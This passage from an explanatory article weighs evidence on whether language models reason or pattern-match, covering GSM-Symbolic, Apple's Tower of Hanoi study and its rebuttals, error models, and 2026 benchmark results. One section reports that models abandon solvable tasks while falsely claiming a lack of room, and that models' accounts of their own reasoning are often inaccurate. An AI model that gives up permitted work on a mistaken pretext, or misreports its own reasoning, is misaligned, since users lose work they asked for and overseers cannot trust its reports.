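Without any training, the method came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and science and beat it on programming. It also kept the variety in answers that reinforcement learning reduces, so it did better than the trained model when both had several attempts. It used nearly nine times as many tokens. Sampling at a low temperature was enough to produce two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, which suggests that ordinary sampling is a poor measure of what a base model can do. Wang and Zhou had shown something similar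 by starting answers with less probable first tokens.

The trained models in this comparison had learned only from the MATH training problems, and their solutions averaged 671 tokens, a small fraction of the length of R1's. Reinforcement learning hardly improved another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, at mathematics and made it worse at programming. Karan and Du give good evidence that some of what short training runs achieve is already available in the base model, but they don't show that sampling could replace the training behind R1.

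### What the makers of leading systems keep private

Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, can split a task among 100 sub-agents that work on different parts in parallel, and K2.6 raised the number to 300 in April. Working in parallel lets the agents do more work at once, but it doesn't by itself lengthen a chain of dependent steps, which requires one agent to continue from another's results.

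Much less is public about the leading commercial systems. OpenAI has cited safety and competitive advantage as reasons for keeping its models' raw chains of thought private. Users of GPT-6 Astra can choose a level of effort, but a higher level could mean one longer chain, a vote among several chains, or a mixture of the two. This uncertainty makes benchmark scores hard to interpret. R1's score on AIME 2024 differed by about seven points depending only on whether one answer or a vote among several was scored.

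### New abilities and better odds

The dispute over reinforcement learning is partly about how rare a solution can be before we say that a model can't produce it. If a problem needs 40 good choices in a row and a base model makes each one correctly 80% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 7,500 attempts. If training raises the figure to 98% per choice, the model will solve it 45% of the time. A user would say that the model had gained an ability, even though it could already make each individual choice before training.

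The result of a pass@k test on the same base model would depend on the number of attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the model has only a 13% chance of finding a solution, so it would usually appear unable to solve the problem, but with 100,000 it would almost certainly succeed. The results of Yue and colleagues and of Karan and Du support the pattern-matching view in one respect, since they suggest that models learn many of the individual steps from the original training text. But to solve a 40-step problem, a model also has to choose the right step at each point, given what it has written so far. The experiments with steered base models suggest that this ability is a large part of what reinforcement learning improves. That fits the view that pattern matching and reasoning differ in degree, because a model can get much better at long problems by becoming slightly more reliable at chaining steps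 it already knows.

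## Whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar problems

A model that has only become more reliable at chaining steps it already knows should do badly on out-of-distribution problems, which differ from its training data in a way that matters. Both camps accept this as a fair test, but they disagree about which problems count as unfamiliar and what else might make a model fail.

### School problems with new numbers

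The questions and answers in GSM8K are public, so a model may have seen them during training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) therefore turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. A model that works out its answers should do about as well on the new versions as on the originals, because the steps are the same.

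The researchers, most of them at Apple, also made some questions longer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The longest version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills over $10, so an hour costs $18. They gave other questions an extra clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

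| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o, but most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. Chance is another possible explanation. The score of a model that gets 80% of such questions right typically varies by about 4 points from one set of 100 to the next, so Gemma2-9B's drop of 8 points is about as large as chance would plausibly produce. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are not statistically significant under the assumptions of their critics, Ivanova and colleagues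 (2025). The number of models that did worse is only weak evidence of a leak, because they all answered the same 100 original questions, whose numbers may have been slightly easier than the replacements.

Chance can't explain the last column. In one of these questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another, Liam buys school supplies at prices that add up to $291, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. Last year's prices don't affect what he pays now, but OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

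One possible defense of the models is that school problems rarely contain useless information, so a reader who knows this convention may look for a use for the small kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight worked examples in which the solution ignores an irrelevant clause. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. These results weaken the defense, but only for small models.

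Adding two conditions to the problems more than halved the small models' scores but hardly affected o1-preview's. It could evidently follow longer solutions, yet it still lost nearly 19 points when the extra clause was irrelevant. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the results can't show whether current models make the same mistake.

### Removing the right option

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, made a simpler change by replacing the correct answer in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct option. A model that merely associates a question with its usual answer can no longer find that answer and has to rule out every other option.

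Accuracy fell for all 16 models, by 10% to 93%. Several large, widely used models scored below chance. Models trained for reasoning lost much less accuracy than the others, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its loss. This is some evidence that newer training methods help with altered questions as well as familiar ones.

The altered questions are harder as well as less familiar. Suppose a model can recognise a right answer 90% of the time and reject any given wrong answer 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will reject all three wrong options only 73% of the time. A score below chance also suggests a bias against the new option, "none of the above". Exam questions often include this option as a filler, so a model may have learned to avoid it, which would also be a learned pattern but a different one from remembering the answer.

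The researchers also compared public exam questions with private ones that models were unlikely to have seen. The models did slightly better on the private questions, so memorised answers don't explain their high scores on the unaltered tests. But when the researchers removed the correct option, accuracy fell further on the public questions than on the private ones, which suggests that memorisation had helped somewhat.

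A model can also get the right answer to a new problem by a method that won't work on the next one. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied this with visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. According to Quanta Magazine, they found that reasoning models could do very well by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". In a hypothetical puzzle, the rule is to keep the largest shape, but the largest shape is also the leftmost one in every example. A model that keeps the leftmost shape will be right until the largest shape appears somewhere else. High scores on such puzzles are therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred the intended rule.

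### Small models and letter puzzles

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University trained language models from scratch on data they had made themselves, so they knew exactly which problems were unfamiliar to the models. The tasks included a 13-letter shift cipher, which turns "COAT" into "PBNG", and a rotation, which turns "APPLE" into "EAPPL", according to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*.

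The team trained a model on one rule and tested it on another, trained it on four-letter words and tested it on words of three or five letters, and inserted meaningless tokens in front of the letters. Accuracy dropped sharply in every case. When the word length changed, the model tried to keep the usual number of steps by adding or removing letters. The researchers concluded that chain of thought is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and that it imitates the form of reasoning without following its principles.

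The usual objection is that these models were trained on very little. If every word in a model's training data has four letters, nothing in the data shows that the rule should carry over to five. "Move each letter 13 places" fits all the examples, but so does "write four letters, each 13 places on". Large models are trained on words, lists and sums of many lengths, which favours the more general rule. Failure on an untrained rule shows even less, since a model can't apply a rule that nothing in its training defines. The study shows that a model can produce fluent steps without having learned the general procedure, but not whether large models have learned it. Shift-cipher tests on GPT-4 and other large models found a mixture of memory and letter-by-letter counting.

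The paper also gives an example from a large model, Google's Gemini. When the researchers asked it whether the United States was founded in a leap year, it correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year, but then concluded that the founding fell in a normal year. The Decoder tried the same question on GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both answered correctly. One question is weak evidence either way, but the example shows that published failures can quickly become outdated.

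### Apple's puzzles

The best-known study of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), is by another Apple team. The team used puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. The main one is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one.

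To move n disks, the player first moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

so each extra disk roughly doubles the work.

The researchers gave the puzzles to reasoning models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and to versions of the same models without long reasoning. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, using up to 64,000 tokens, and a program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks.

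Two other findings attracted more attention. As puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but near the point of collapse they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The Decoder notes that a New York University study of formal grammars found something similar. And when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, they still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models are limited in following logical steps, and concluded that they had not developed general problem-solving ability. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* cited the results as proof that reasoning models still can't reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

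### Lists too long to write

The first version of the study included cases that no model could have solved. The table uses an estimate of about 10 tokens per Hanoi move from Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written largely with the help of Claude Opus. The last column shows the chance that a model completes the list of moves without a mistake if it gets each move wrong 0.3% of the time.

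| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 91% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | below 0.001% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

Listing every move for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would take about five times the output limit. Lawsen had models write a short program that prints the moves instead, and several solved the puzzle this way in under 5,000 tokens. He admits he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The test also doesn't show much about reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could reproduce from memory.

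Shojaee and colleagues later removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that the collapse begins at a few hundred moves, far below the length limit, and that the first wrong move comes early. With eight disks, the first illegal move came at around move 40 of 255, which the length limit can't explain.

Lawsen's other objection was about a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the study had counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them too, but replied that the models' accuracy had already collapsed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and that the models usually made a mistake within the first five.

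Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials at each size. On solvable river crossings, the model had little trouble with boats for two or four people, even with 100 pairs. The hard cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers had the model produce a few moves at a time and continue from the resulting position, so it never had to write a long list. It still began to fail at around eight disks.

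With a boat for four, one pair can ferry all the others across, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro could do this, but it had trouble with eight-disk Hanoi, which takes 255 moves. The solutions don't differ much in length, so length can't be the main obstacle. Each crossing repeats the previous one with a new pair, while each Hanoi move depends on where all the disks are, which the model struggled to track.

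### Giving up and slipping

If a model says a task is too long and stops, a program that checks moves counts this as an ordinary failure. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) separated this kind of failure from others on Tower of Hanoi puzzles that all fit within the models' limits. A panel of language models read each failed attempt and judged whether the model had stopped because of a supposed lack of room.

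| Model | Share of failures that were abandoned attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Apple's study relied most on the top two models. This supports Lawsen's suspicion that many of their failures were refusals to write a long list, and it may explain why their reasoning got shorter. In attempts where models expressed this worry, they overestimated their token use by about 24%. Training a model on successful solutions without such remarks made the remarks less than half as frequent and improved its accuracy.

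But an abandoned attempt wouldn't necessarily have succeeded if the model had continued. A model that says it lacks room may also be stopping for another reason, since models' accounts of their own reasoning are often inaccurate. And the models that rarely gave up failed mostly by making wrong moves, which occurred in nearly nine in ten of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures.

The last column of the earlier table suggests why such failures look like a sudden collapse. An extra disk doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. If a model's skill at each move stayed the same, a 90% success rate at one size would fall to 81% with one more disk, then to 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% with each further disk.

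Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue for a more specific version of this explanation. Attention should pick out only the few tokens that matter at each step, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. In a long text these small errors add up, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. They derive a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it becomes

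accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The curve starts flatter and then falls faster than it would with independent errors.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. (Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models.) In their Hanoi task, they labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't fit, and put a simple method in the prompt. To find which disk to move, the model writes the move number in binary and looks for the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the model moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists, and the formula described the fall well.

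A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline, so the fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism. A test on multiplication is more convincing. Raju and Netrapalli prompted the model to label each digit with its place, writing 407 as 4x² + 0x + 7, which should make it easier to attend to the right digits. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. Flash could evidently multiply better than its usual scores suggested, although the new prompt may also have led it to use a different method.

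If Raju and Netrapalli are right, the models weren't failing for lack of a method, which would explain why supplying one didn't prevent the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues rule out a different source of error, the random drawing of tokens. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with random drawing, but collapsed at eight disks when they had it always pick the most probable token. Noise inside the attention layers would remain in both cases.

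One result in Apple's study is harder to explain by noise alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in the river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had rarely seen larger river crossings because the web has few examples of them. This fits the pattern-matching view, which predicts that familiarity matters more than length. Lawsen's explanation is that a simple rule gives every Hanoi move, while other puzzles require a search. Both explanations could be true, and the study can't separate them because the more familiar puzzle is also the one that needs no search.

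### Whether the failure persists

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, and that it would be interesting to run the tests again. OpenAI makes those models, and he gave no figures. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the tests to nine puzzles and includes GPT-5 Pro, but that model predates the ones he means. His claim is plausible, given how much less often newer models give up, but it needs an independent test.

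Such a test might not change many minds. Kambhampati thinks Apple's study exposed an "inference horizon", the limit of a model's training and of its ability to follow steps, and that newer models have extended it. He considers it more likely that they draw on a growing number of examples than that they have learned the algorithm, so a model that solved ten disks would not refute him. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published similar results, told the magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning.

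### The results of 2026

Models have begun to solve problems that experts find hard. One example is OpenAI's unit-distance proof, from May, which is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For four points, the most is five, from two equilateral triangles that share a side. Other mathematicians can check a published proof without access to the model, but Quanta Magazine's account doesn't say who has done so. Without the raw chain of thought, nobody outside OpenAI can check how the model found the proof.

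FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch has declared the tier saturated, so an organisation other than OpenAI has accepted the result.

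ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly how systems handle unfamiliar problems, using small interactive games whose rules they have to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two earlier models failed. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect but didn't commit to it, and went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely to settle on a false rule and act on it at length. GPT-5.5's attempts look like a search for the nearest familiar game, although a person might well begin the same way.

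GPT-6 Astra did far better. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare the model with others. This is the best-checked of the three results, because ARC Prize ran both tests itself.

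Both runs used the same model, so the 37-point gap shows that how the software manages the record of earlier play evidently has a large effect on what the model can do. Someone who sees written text as working memory would expect this. It also means that the higher score is partly due to the software. Kambhampati and Mitchell make a similar point about AI systems generally, which often rely on ordinary programs to guide the model and check its output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for instance, uses the proof checker Lean.

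### Why neither side has won

The successes rule out the crudest form of pattern matching, since a model can't have memorized the rules of a game that wasn't in its training data. But a proof can be new as a whole even if every step resembles steps in published papers. The companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't calculate how well it covers a given problem. Even with access, they would find it hard to say how similar two proofs must be for one to count as a variation on the other.

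Kambhampati can therefore accept all of these results and still call the method approximate retrieval. He points out that programs and proofs are either right or wrong, which makes them ideal for training by reward.

The failures don't settle the question either. A person who understands the Tower of Hanoi perfectly would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves. A model might fail because it stops early, because it makes a stray error, or because the puzzle has no solution. Only some failures are evidence about how the model solves problems, and a score of zero doesn't distinguish them from the rest. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative results, especially those from small open models, may not apply to the newest systems.

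The results for o1-preview suggest that a model can use more than one method, although both sides tend to assume it has only one. The model's accuracy barely fell on problems with long solutions, but it still took 10% off Liam's bill without a valid reason. A model may calculate each step correctly while relying on familiar patterns to choose the steps.

### What a decisive test would need

A better test would compare two problems that differ mainly in familiarity. The Tower of Hanoi has a suitable variant in which a disk may move only to a neighbouring peg. Moving n disks from the first peg to the third then takes 3ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 242, close to the 255 that eight disks need under the ordinary rules. The variant needs no search because the player never has more than two legal moves, one of which undoes the previous move.

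If a model follows the rules it is given, it should do about as well on 242 moves of the variant as on 255 moves of the original. If it depends on familiar sequences, it should do much worse on the variant, even with the rules in the prompt. If the difference between the two is one of degree, the gap in performance should shrink steadily as the training data include more examples of the variant. The researchers would have to write down these predictions, and how large a gap would count as meaningful, before running the test.

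Researchers would also need a model with searchable training data, to count how often each version appears. A program should check every move and record whether the model made an illegal one, lost track of the position or stopped. The researchers should have the model continue from the latest position in short stretches, so that the length of the answer doesn't affect the result. Partway through, they could replace the written position with another legal one. A model that computes its moves from the position should continue correctly from the new one, while a model that reproduces a stored sequence should continue with the moves that followed the old one.

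An academic group could run all of this on an open model. To do the same with GPT-6 Astra or its competitors, independent researchers would need the developer to search the training data for them, switch off outside tools and release the raw chains of thought.
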